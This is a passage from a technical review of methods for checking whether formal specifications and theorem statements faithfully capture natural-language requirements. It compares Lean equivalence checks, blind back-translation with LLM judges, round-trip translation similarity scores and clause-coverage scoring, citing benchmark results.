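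However, the reference and version B are logically equivalent, because Lean has accepted a proof of each. An unrestricted prover could therefore prove the "if and only if" by proving each side without using the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the starker example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which are logically equivalent because Lean's library proves both.

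Equivalence is a useful test for traffic rules and postconditions because a traffic rule is true in only some situations and a postcondition is satisfied by only some outputs. The solver can check whether the original formula and the one that comes back hold in the same cases. A theorem is true in every case, so all theorems are equivalent in this sense, and a round trip on theorem statements needs a stricter test. The problem gets worse as provers get better. Under two of the four prompts that Li and colleagues tried, a language model proved that each statement implied the other for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning.

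The remedy is to limit what a proof may use. Liu et al. (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, introduced a restricted two-way check called BEq, which made no false acceptances on 200 expert-labelled pairs. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaced BEq's language model with fixed proof scripts. Their simplest version uses `exact?`, a Lean command that searches the library for a result that finishes the proof, and accepts the proof only if it uses the other statement. This version recognized 30.9% of the correct formalizations in their test set, while BEq+, which tries several more strategies, recognized 48.3%.

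Checking that a proof mentions the other statement turns out not to be enough, because the proof may mention it and not need it. Li and colleagues instead decide in advance which steps count as rewording:

- rearranging the logic;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library;
- changing variables;
- simple weakenings, such as dropping one part of an "and".

Their program then inspects the finished proof for anything else. On 100 non-equivalent pairs that they assembled to test such checks, BEq+ accepted 54 and their check accepted none. The gap was much smaller on ordinary pairs, where 95.8% of BEq+'s acceptances were correct, compared with 100% of theirs. Both missed more than a third of the equivalent pairs. Having a language model write the proofs, then auditing them, raised the number of equivalent pairs recognized from 266 to 330 out of 407, and still none of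 the 104 non-equivalent pairs were accepted.

A failure in Lean therefore carries less information than `sat` from an SMT solver, because `sat` means the solver found a situation in which the two statements differ, while a failure in Lean means only that the search found no proof. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) makes this point about BEq+, which found no proof for 39.3% of the pairs in a subset labelled equivalent. Wu and colleagues applied a BEq-style check to 322 statements that models had translated into Lean from other proof assistants and that Lean had accepted. Of these, 174 passed, and the other 148 are a mixture of wrong translations and missed proofs, in unknown proportions.

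All these Lean checks assume that the reference is right, so a candidate that copies a mistake from it will pass. Poiroux and colleagues found formalization errors in 118 of the 371 entries in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a widely used set of undergraduate exercises. In a round trip, the reference is the formula y, which nobody has checked yet.

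## Does a back-translator that never sees the requirement catch more errors?

A solver can show that two formulas differ, but it can't compare either of them with the requirement. A direct judge makes that comparison in one call to a language model. Amster and colleagues argue that such a judge is weakened by being told what the specification should mean before reading it. Their tool, claimcheck, hides the requirement from the model that reads the specification.

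### The argument for hiding it

A person who knows that a contract is meant for sorting may read into it a condition that it lacks, and a language model may do the same. The model may do this even when told to read literally, but it can't fill the gap from a requirement it never receives.

In a related effect that psychologists call anchoring, people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even when that number is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in language models that grade text, since an earlier score often remains in the model's input when it grades again. Amster and colleagues summarize the result as the old score pulling the new one towards it even when the old score carries no information. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how grades also shift with prompt details, such as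 the order of the grading criteria or the score attached to a reference answer. These studies make it plausible that a requirement biases the reading of a formula, but they don't show it, because both are about numerical grades.

### Two calls on one contract

Nada Amin, one of the researchers, wrote the first version of claimcheck for a hackathon, and the company Midspiral announced it in February 2026. One of the contracts in the paper, shown here with its variables renamed, comes with the requirement to remove the front element from an array and return the result:

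```
method remove_front(items: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
  requires items.Length > 0
  ensures rest[..] == items[0..items.Length - 1]
```

A Dafny slice includes its start index and excludes its end index, so this contract keeps everything except the final element. Given [4, 7, 9], the method should return [7, 9], but the contract requires [4, 7]. The error is easy to overlook because the result has the right length and consists of neighbouring elements of `items`. The correct slice is `items[1..]`.

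In the first call, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the contract without the requirement and describes what the contract guarantees. It writes that `rest` holds the elements of `items` from index 0 to `items.Length - 1`, adding in brackets that this means "all elements except the last one". In the second call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the requirement and this description, but not the contract. It answers that the two disagree, because the requirement removes the first element and the description removes the last.

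The words in brackets matter. In ordinary English, "from index 0 to items.Length − 1" includes both ends, which would be the whole array.

A translator that never sees the requirement can still get clues to it from names and comments. The translator could see the name `remove_front`, but described the contract correctly anyway. Sun and colleagues replaced such names with `foo` when they tested Clover. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) strip the comments from Lean theorems before back-translating them blind. Competition problems are harder to disguise, since a model may recognize a famous one from its formal statement alone.

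The translator's prompt also lists structures that add no meaning, such as double negation, and tells it to leave them out. The judge's prompt lists harmless rewrites and common mismatches, such as a wrong constant or a missing condition. An early version told the judge to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt. The tested version simply asks whether the two texts express the same guarantee.

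### A benchmark with harmless edits

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a specification. The 362 Dafny pairs come from CloverBench. The others use theorem statements from PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from a university mathematics competition. Of these, 1,296 are in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

Most benchmarks of this kind take correct pairs, damage some of them, and test whether a checker finds the damage. A checker could then do well by detecting that a statement had been edited, without assessing its meaning. Amster and colleagues therefore also made 1,029 edits that change the text but preserve the meaning, and labelled the results faithful. In a Dafny contract for swapping two integers, for example, they merged two postconditions into one with `&&`. In the theorem statements, they rewrote the original statement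 P in forms such as "P and true", "P or false" and "not not P".

They also made sure these edits didn't change the meaning. Dafny had to prove each rewritten contract equivalent to the original, and Lean had to do the same for each rewritten theorem. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewrites that are valid for any P.

The main measure is macro recall, the average of two percentages: the share of faithful pairs that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it flags. If d is the chance of flagging an unfaithful specification and f the chance of flagging a faithful one, macro recall is

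(d + (1 − f)) / 2.

A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of pairs. A checker that flagged every edited Lean statement would score 73%, because it would catch every defect but reject more than half of the faithful statements. It would score 100% if there were no harmless edits.

### Fewer false alarms

The plain direct judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw the requirement and the specification and could answer only yes or no. Amster and colleagues also gave this judge the same lists of harmless rewrites and common mismatches that claimcheck's judge had, to test whether any advantage for claimcheck came only from its longer prompt. The table gives macro recall in percent, with margins of error between 1.7 and 3.8 points.

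| What the judge received | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Requirement, specification and lists | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Requirement and specification, with claimcheck's full judge prompt | 82.0 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 86.7 |
| Requirement, specification and blind back-translation, with the full prompt | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
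| Requirement and blind back-translation, with the full prompt (claimcheck) | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck beat the plain judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the judge with the lists by 4.2 to 6.0. But most of this gain came from accepting more faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck flagged 88.4% of the defective statements, while the direct judge with the lists flagged 95.9%. In numbers of statements, claimcheck raised about 80 false alarms where the direct judge raised 186, but it missed about 77 defects where the direct judge missed 27. It also caught slightly fewer defects on Isabelle and Rocq. Only on Dafny did it catch more, 94.5% compared with 92.3%, a difference of about four contracts.

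Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error would do. At the rates above, if 100 of 1,000 Lean statements were unfaithful, the direct judge with the lists would flag about 361 statements and miss 4 unfaithful ones, while claimcheck would flag about 202 and miss 12. If a person reads every flagged statement, claimcheck saves nearly half the reading. Somebody about to build a library on these theorems might prefer to read the extra 160 statements and miss fewer errors.

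Some of the false alarms may also have been correct. The labels for unedited theorems assume that PutnamBench is right, but similar collections contain mistakes. In another dataset, Mei and Douglas found 18 mistranslations among 245 statements labelled correct. A judge that rejects such a statement is wrongly marked down, and is marked down again each time it rejects a harmless rewrite of that statement.

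The defects are a bigger problem. Of the 1,380 defective pairs, 763 (55%) negate the whole theorem. These make up 92% of the defects in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and almost any judge can see that a statement and its opposite disagree. In those two languages, "P and true", "P or false" and "not not P" account for about 45% of the faithful pairs, so the scores depend heavily on whether a judge is distracted by odd but meaningless structure, which the translator is instructed to remove. But claimcheck also accepted more of the unedited originals than the direct judge with the lists, so this isn't the whole explanation.

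The Lean defects are more varied. About half change a number or swap `<` with `≤`, details that are often lost in prose. Amster and colleagues don't report which defects claimcheck missed, but the negations are so easy to catch that most of the misses are probably among these small changes. (A few may not be defects, since nobody checked that every changed number changes the meaning.) The 182 defective Dafny contracts are also more realistic than negated theorems. Blind back-translation may therefore suit short contracts better than theorem statements with many exact bounds. But the Dafny sample is small, and the two methods gave different results on only 33 pairs, with claimcheck right on 24 of them.

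### Removing one part at a time

Hiding the requirement is only one difference between claimcheck and a direct judge. To test its effect alone, Amster and colleagues showed the requirement to the back-translator and left everything else unchanged. The share of defects caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful specifications accepted stayed level or rose, so macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. You would expect this if a translator who knows the requirement reads it into the specification.

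A blind back-translator catches more errors than one that has seen the requirement, but on three of the four languages it caught fewer than a well-prompted direct judge.

Amster and colleagues also removed the back-translation and had claimcheck's judge compare the requirement directly with the specification, using the full judge prompt. On every language, this version scored below the simpler direct judge with the lists, and on Rocq it scored below even the plain direct judge. The longer prompt and more detailed answer format therefore don't explain claimcheck's advantage.

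Showing claimcheck's judge the specification as well as the back-translation, which could let it catch mistakes in the translation, lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The judge's acceptance rate for faithful theorems fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points. The averages imply that it also caught a few more of the defective ones, so you might still want to show it both for a high-stakes theorem.

The lists could have given away answers, because they name some of the rewrites that Amster and colleagues used to make the harmless edits. Removing some of those rewrites from the lists changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points.

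### The gain depends on the judge

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, keeping Claude Haiku 4.5 as the translator. In these runs the judge saw both the specification and the back-translation. The table shows macro recall for Lean and Dafny.

| Judge | Lean, plain | Lean, with lists | Lean, claimcheck | Dafny, plain | Dafny, with lists | Dafny, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
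| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

Back-translation made DeepSeek a usable judge on Lean, where it had been barely better than chance. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off and had to answer yes or no, so much of the gain may have come simply from having the specification worked out in English first. With Gemini, back-translation changed the results by less than a point in either direction on all four languages, compared with the lists alone.

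A single plain call to Gemini also scored higher on Lean than the best version of claimcheck with Claude Sonnet, 94.6% compared with 87.9%. Trying a stronger judge is easier than adding a translation step. Amster and colleagues didn't test Gemini with the specification hidden, though hiding it worked better for Claude, so the sweep may understate what back-translation can add. But Gemini's score leaves little room for improvement on this benchmark, and stronger judges will leave less.

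### The experiment that back-translation lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, had already compared the two methods and found that the direct judge did better. They used DeepSeek-V3 for every task and tested the methods on problems from China's university entrance exam that language models had translated into Lean, with people labeling which translations were correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
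|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, then comparison | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of a checker's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of actual positives that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Yu and colleagues are inconsistent about which answer counts as positive. In one passage, they describe a false positive as a wrong statement that passes the check, which would make "correct" the positive answer. In another, they interpret the round trip's low recall as missed inconsistencies, which would make "wrong" the positive answer. The first reading is more likely, because under the second, DeepSeek-V3 would have caught every error as a direct judge, and direct judges elsewhere miss many.

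On the first reading, for every 100 faithful statements in the set, the direct judge accepted all 100, along with 37 wrong ones. The round trip accepted 50 faithful statements and about 4 wrong ones. It accepted about a tenth as many errors but lost because it rejected half of the faithful statements.

Part of the disagreement with claimcheck may come from the scoring, because F1 gives no credit for rejecting wrong statements. If more than about 60% of the statements were faithful, the round trip would have had the higher macro recall. Yu and colleagues say only that they kept some wrong statements in the set, without giving the proportion.

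The scoring can't explain why the round trip rejected half of the faithful statements, when claimcheck accepted 87% of the faithful ones in Lean. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues used real mistakes by models, while Amster and colleagues planted theirs. But in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), which used planted errors, back-translation also did worse than a direct judge. With each method set to reject 3% of the faithful Lean statements, back-translation caught 58.9% of the errors and the direct judge caught 63.3%. Both did worst on errors in the types of variables, catching 40% and 42%. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because this is a workshop paper and its text gives 2,183 pairs while its table adds up to 2,132.

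Using one model for both steps doesn't explain the loss either. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini as both translator and judge, macro recall changed by at most 1.1 points.

The wording of the prompts is a more plausible explanation. In claimcheck's benchmark, adding the lists to the direct judge's prompt raised macro recall by up to 15 points, more than back-translation added for Claude. Yu and colleagues gave their direct judge four criteria and told it to break the problem into components and reason step by step. They published that prompt but not the one for the round trip. A literal back-translation of a Lean theorem includes details that the exam question leaves unstated, such as the domain of a function, and a judge without a list of harmless differences could easily reject a correct translation over them. This would explain the low recall, but nobody has rerun the experiment with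 different prompts.

LeanScorer, the method Yu and colleagues propose, uses no back-translation and beat both other methods. A model first splits the requirement into its conditions and conclusions, then compares each one with the Lean statement, which makes a missing condition harder to overlook. However, when Mei and Douglas ran LeanScorer with GPT-5.5 on three other datasets, it rejected between 28% and 54% of the statements labelled correct. It did accept fewer wrong statements than GPT-5.5 did when judging directly.

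### Direct judges on errors that models made

Agarwal and colleagues' work is a useful check on claimcheck's figures for direct judges, because they studied real errors, which they found by running tests. They gave GPT-5.3 Codex the problem statement and a few test cases, and asked it to judge 527 of its own Verus specifications.

| Judge's answer | Passed the tests (336) | Failed a test (191) |
|---|---|---|
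| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The macro recall is 83.3%, close to what Claude Sonnet scored as a plain judge on planted errors. Before the check, 36% of the specifications were wrong, compared with 14% of those the judge accepted. A direct judge is therefore worth running, but it misses some errors.

One specification in the study shows the kind of error that a blind back-translation should expose. The problem was to pair up the whole numbers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the numbers in a pair are not both even, which allows 3 and 6 even though they share the factor 3. A translator who knows the problem may recognize the evenness test as part of a test for common factors, but one who doesn't can only write "the two numbers are not both even", which plainly differs from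 the requirement. Agarwal and colleagues didn't try back-translation, so it is unknown how many of the 49 missed errors it would have caught.

Mei and Douglas tested direct judges on Lean statements, first with one pair per call and then with 16. The table shows how many wrong statements each judge accepted.

| Dataset | Wrong statements | GPT-5.5, one pair | GPT-5.5, 16 pairs | Claude Opus 4.6, one pair | Claude Opus 4.6, 16 pairs |
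|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 289 | 28 | 45 | 72 | 88 |
| Graduate problems | 106 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 42 |
| ProofNet | 204 | 26 | 38 | 44 | 56 |

Both models missed more errors when they judged pairs in batches, perhaps because neighbouring pairs influenced their answers or because the models gave each pair less attention. Judging one pair at a time is an easy improvement.

Mei and Douglas run both a direct judge and blind back-translation, add numerical tests and a check for empty theorems, and flag a statement if any of these finds a problem. On the special functions, the combined check missed only 5 of the 289 wrong statements, but it also flagged 45% of the correct ones. Mei and Douglas don't report how many errors back-translation alone would have caught.

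In one case, neither method caught the error. A reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in part of the complex plane, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that the list was complete and that the real parts of the zeros also increased. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so at least one has a smaller real part than the first zero listed. Lean could prove anything from these contradictory assumptions.

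A literal back-translation would have mentioned real parts where the source has absolute values. Either the translator blurred the difference or the judge treated it as harmless. Mei and Douglas found the contradiction by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing that the proof still worked.

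## How well do similarity scores for back-translated prose track meaning?

A program that sorts thousands of specifications needs a numerical score, rather than a judge's written opinion, for how closely each back-translation matches its requirement. It can then set a threshold or rank candidates. Machine translation researchers tried such scores on round trips between languages long before anyone formalized requirements with language models, and for years most of them thought the results were useless.

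### What went wrong in machine translation

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether a similarity score for back-translated text could identify the best of five free online translation systems. Each system translated four texts of about 100 sentences, two from French tourist websites and two from European Parliament debates, and then translated its own output back, which gave 20 round trips. Somers used BLEU to score the forward translation against a human translation and the returned text against the original. BLEU takes the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word runs in one text that also occur in the other, and combines the four shares into a score from 0 to 1.

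The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.04, but it would be near 1 if the round trip were a good guide. Another measure of word overlap gave 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. In a second experiment, one system translated three easy texts, including the story of Goldilocks, and three hard ones. The forward scores were higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

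Two of Somers's examples show how the score can mislead. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian, but the translation back into English introduced errors, giving "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". The system also turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", which came back as "tit for tat", unchanged from the original.

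Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blame copying for most of the old negative results. Older systems often copied words they didn't know into the output unchanged. If a system leaves "Biotech" untranslated in its German output, its forward score falls, but the word returns intact. A better system writes "Biotechnologie", which returns as "Biotechnology" and no longer matches the original.

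Zhuo and colleagues built older-style systems for six language directions and ran them with and without copying. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and between 0.99 and 1.00 without it. Removing copying also raised the correlation between the systems' rankings in all six directions, but only to between 0.20 and 1.00, so a few extreme scores probably dominate the score correlations. Copying could also distort similarity scores for back-translations of formulas when they repeat predicate names word for word, as those of the Texas statutes tended to.

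### Good at ranking systems, poor at judging sentences

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, kept the round trip and replaced BLEU with measures based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

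cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

One of their measures compares whole sentences in this way. The other, BERTScore, matches each word or part of a word with the most similar one in the other sentence.

One study tested round-trip similarity scores on human-rated systems from a 2019 translation competition, using Google Translate to translate their output back. For the 22 English–German systems, round-trip BLEU correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 and BERTScore at 0.95. Over all eight directions out of English, the correlations averaged 0.22 for BLEU and 0.65 for BERTScore.

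The choice of return system mattered too. Moon and colleagues tried eight of them for English–German, and the correlation for BLEU ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, while for whole-sentence embeddings it never fell below 0.90. They suspect that some return systems repair mistakes, for example by restoring "Kim Jong Un" after the forward translation has shortened it to "Kim". Language models can make similar repairs when they formalize an incomplete description.

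These correlations are for whole systems, averaged over many sentences. For single sentences, Moon and colleagues checked whether the score ranked pairs of translations the same way people had. Their averages for BERTScore imply that it did so for about 56% of pairs into English and 63% out of English, where guessing would give 50%. The single-sentence results are the ones that apply to somebody checking a contract. The method that Crone, Power and Weldon (2021) describe in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* also fell short of the best methods of the time, although they thought the approach might suit some language pairs.

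Recent language models have made round trips a credible way to rank translators again. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had a model compare each returned text with the original and mark the errors. The resulting ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings by users of LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The sample was small, though, with three models in two versions each. Skorobogat and colleagues also found that models told to translate faithfully mostly reproduced awkward phrasing instead of correcting it, which is encouraging for the return translation. But the correlation is again evidence about ranking models, and a good translator can still get a particular clause wrong.

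### Five scores on one pair of sentences

Suppose the requirement "the alarm sounds if the pressure is at least 50" is wrongly formalized as `pressure > 50`. An accurate back-translation of that formula is "the alarm sounds if the pressure is more than 50", which disagrees with the requirement only when the pressure is exactly 50. A back-translation of a correct formula might be "the alarm goes off at a pressure of 50 or above". A useful similarity score should be lower for the first back-translation than for the second.

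| Score | "more than 50" (wrong) | "50 or above" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | Probably very high | Probably high |
| NLI in both directions | Entailment in one direction only | Entailment in both |
| A model's yes or no | No, if the model notices | Yes |
| Clause-by-clause coverage | Reduced, if the model notices | Full |

BLEU ranks the two the wrong way round. The wrong sentence shares 8 of its 10 words with the requirement, 6 of its 9 two-word runs, 5 of its 8 three-word runs and 4 of its 7 four-word runs, so its score is

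(8/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66.

The correct paraphrase shares no three-word run with the requirement, which makes the product zero. (Some versions of BLEU replace the zero with a small positive number.)

Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but a small change in wording may barely change their scores. The nearest evidence comes from *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which planted errors in the Lean statement of an algebra problem and compared each faulty version with the correct one. BERTScore stayed at 1.00, to two decimal places, both when 2x = 5y was changed to 2x = 8y and when x ≠ 0 was changed to x = 0. An unrelated theorem scored 0.90, so nearly the whole useful range lies between 0.90 and 1. This evidence covers only one theorem, and the texts compared were in Lean, not English.

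Embeddings detect some changes that word overlap misses. Moon and colleagues ranked 8,000 pairs of sentences by similarity. In one pair, one sentence swapped two names from the other, making Macleod Trail a tower at the south end of Southport Tower. BERTScore ranked this pair 7,505th, near the bottom, while BLEU ranked it 2,942nd.

NLI can distinguish the alarm sentences if the model interprets them correctly. An alarm that sounds at 50 or more also sounds above 50, so the requirement entails the back-translation. The back-translation doesn't entail the requirement, because it doesn't require the alarm to sound at exactly 50. Only a check from back-translation to requirement therefore reveals the error, and a failure in that direction means the specification is too weak. Checking both directions can also flag harmless differences, because an explicit back-translation often contains details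 that the requirement doesn't strictly entail. On the Texas statutes, an NLI model tended to treat wordier back-translations as stricter rules.

A model's yes-or-no judgment can also be right about this pair, but a program can't use it to choose between two candidates that both got a yes, or to trade missed errors against false alarms by moving a threshold.

### Counting clauses in both directions

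*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* introduces a score called clausal coverage as part of Monty, a tool that turns English assertions about Java methods into executable ones. A model back-translates the formal assertion, then looks for each substantive clause of the requirement in the back-translation and each clause of the back-translation in the requirement. It scores the match from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for a perfect match. Monty repeats the scoring eight times and rejects candidates whose average is below 0.6.

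The paper's running example is the method `add(index, element)` of Java's `ArrayList`, which inserts an element into a list and shifts the later ones along. The requirement is that, if the index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. In a list of two elements, the valid indices are 0, 1 and 2, because you can also insert at the end. One candidate assertion covered only indices "less than the list size before the insertion", which leaves out 2. The judge detected the missing case, and the candidate averaged 0.525, just low enough to be rejected.

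The missed boundary may not explain the whole deduction. Leaving out a case makes an assertion weaker, so it should still hold whenever the method works correctly. This candidate failed when Monty ran it against the method, so it evidently contained another mistake. The scoring prompt also lists "whether endpoints are included or excluded" among the things to compare but instructs the model to ignore fine-grained details, so the alarm example could be scored either way.

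Another candidate scored a perfect 1.0 but was wrong. It compared the two elements by calling a method on one of them, which crashes if that element is null, Java's value for "no object". In the back-translation, the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which is also how most people would describe the correct version. No score for the prose could have caught the error, because the error did not appear in the prose.

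The developers tested Monty on 541 assertion tasks from 22 Java classes. To compare clausal coverage with other scores, they used AUC, short for "area under the curve". If you pick one correct candidate and one incorrect candidate at random, with scores s⁺ and s⁻, then

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. No threshold enters into it, so AUC measures how well a score orders candidates, not how well any one cutoff works. The comparison used the open model GPT-oss:

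| Score | Main set | Buggy code | False assertions | Human-written | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, no back-translation | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.690 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Back-translation, simple question about equivalence | 0.565 | 0.464 | 0.682 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| Back-translation, NLI in both directions | 0.554 | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.737 | 0.608 |
| Clausal coverage without context | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
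| Clausal coverage | 0.611 | 0.510 | 0.744 | 0.664 | 0.659 |

Clausal coverage did best overall, but its AUC of 0.659 means it ranks a correct candidate above an incorrect one only about two times in three. This is close to BERTScore's result for single translated sentences.

The improvement may come from the extra information in the full version rather than from the clauses. That version also gives the model the method's parameters, documentation and return value, along with worked examples. Without this context, clausal coverage scored 0.618, slightly below the direct judge, which did receive the code's context. The developers didn't try NLI with the same context, so the table doesn't show that clausal coverage is a better way to compare two texts. On the buggy code, a set of only 20 tasks, adding context lowered the AUC from 0.600 to 0.510, perhaps because the code contradicted the requirement.

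Two-way NLI did best on the 39 human-written requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requirements in the main set by describing the reference assertions, so they were themselves back-translations. Real requirements are probably more like the human-written set, but that set is small, and one of the developers wrote it.

### How a weak score fits into a precise system

Despite the weak score, about 92% of the assertions that Monty returned for the main set were correct. It gets there by combining the score with several other steps:

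1. A model writes five candidate assertions.
2. Monty discards those that don't compile and runs the rest on automatically generated inputs to see whether they hold for the method.
3. It discards candidates that score below 0.6 for clausal coverage.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate that held in the tests and the highest-scoring one that failed.
5. If both exist, it finds an input on which they differ and asks the user which result is right. In the experiments, a program with the reference answer played the user.

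If no candidate survives, Monty returns nothing. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, this accounts for nearly all of the improvement over using the first candidate. The first candidate was correct in 312 of the 416 main tasks and wrong in 104. Monty returned 315 correct assertions and, judging by its published precision, about 29 wrong ones.

With GPT-oss, 85.3% of first candidates were right, and Monty's precision was 92.8%. Using only the similarity score's threshold would have given 88.1%, so the score contributed perhaps three points. Much of the rest probably came from the tests. Every requirement in the main set is true of its method, so a failed test suggests a bad translation. On 66 tasks with deliberately false or misleading requirements, where that reasoning doesn't hold, precision was 61.3% with GPT-oss and 22.7% with Qwen. Questions to the user can't have contributed much,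 because the developers counted only nine main-set tasks per model where a question could have led to a correct answer.

Monty has less room to improve on stronger models. On a sample of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on the first attempt 90.6% of the time, and Monty raised precision to 92.6%.

### Scores that skip the back-translation

FormalAlign was an early attempt to learn a score directly from pairs of prose and Lean. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters and averaged two numbers from it. The similarity score is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the two texts. The certainty score measures how strongly the model expects the formal statement after reading the prose. For a statement of n tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

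exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

Averaging over the whole statement hides small errors. Suppose writing `>` in place of `≥` lowers the probability of one token from 0.95 to 0.01. The certainty score falls by about 9% in a statement of 50 tokens and by about 2% in one of 200.

Lu and colleagues tested FormalAlign's score by mixing each correct statement with 21 wrong ones. On basic theorems from Lean's library, FormalAlign picked the correct statement 99.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GPT-4. On one set of competition problems, GPT-4 did better, at 68.3% to FormalAlign's 64.6%. Embedding similarity alone found the correct statement for only 20% to 45% of the items, depending on the dataset, which is a reason for caution when using it to choose among candidates.

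Lu and colleagues also compared FormalAlign with human experts on 80 statements. The experts' answers matched the labels 79.6% of the time on average, and FormalAlign's matched 65%. Some of the expert answers marked wrong may have been correct, because one of the planted errors was to declare an extra real variable and never use it, which doesn't change what a theorem asserts. GPT-4o's score of 47.5% is also suspect. Lu and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave GPT-4o the highest accuracy, but accepting every statement or rejecting every statement, one or the other, would have scored at least 50%.

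Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, provide a newer test, with mathematics experts labelling what models actually wrote. The problems are at postgraduate or research level, and the experts judged only Lean output that compiled. The published rates correspond to 242 statements, of which 43 were faithful:

| Scorer | Faithful statements accepted (of 43) | Unfaithful statements rejected (of 199) |
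|---|---|---|
| BLEU against a reference | 29 | 104 |
| Panel of three language models | 4 | 186 |
| BEq+ | 8 | 187 |
| SA-Pass | 40 | 199 |

The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each asked three times, with a majority vote. It agreed with the experts on 78.5% of the statements, less than the 82% it would have reached by rejecting every statement. The panel accepted 9% of the faithful statements and 7% of the unfaithful ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling the two apart.

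Han and colleagues propose SA-Pass, which breaks a trusted reference theorem into smaller statements that together have the same meaning. Lean then checks that the candidate implies each statement and that the statements together imply the candidate. This works very well, but it needs a reference theorem, which someone with a new requirement doesn't have.

The same panel did better on ProofNet's undergraduate exercises, where it accepted 64 of 72 faithful statements and rejected 8 of 18 unfaithful ones. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their own problems have longer statements, often with several conclusions, and each reference solution defines four or five auxiliary objects, while ProofNet's define none. A threshold tuned on short statements may therefore be useless on long ones, and checking this would require expert labels for long statements.

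## Can back-translation find theorem statements that were formalized wrongly?

A proof assistant checks the proof of whatever statement its user enters, even if that statement isn't the intended one. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, someone wants to formalize "there are infinitely many odd numbers", but the translator writes a Lean statement about primes instead. Lean will still accept a proof, because there are also infinitely many primes. Anyone who read a back-translation would notice the wrong word. Most misformalizations are harder to spot, and some read exactly like the intended theorem.

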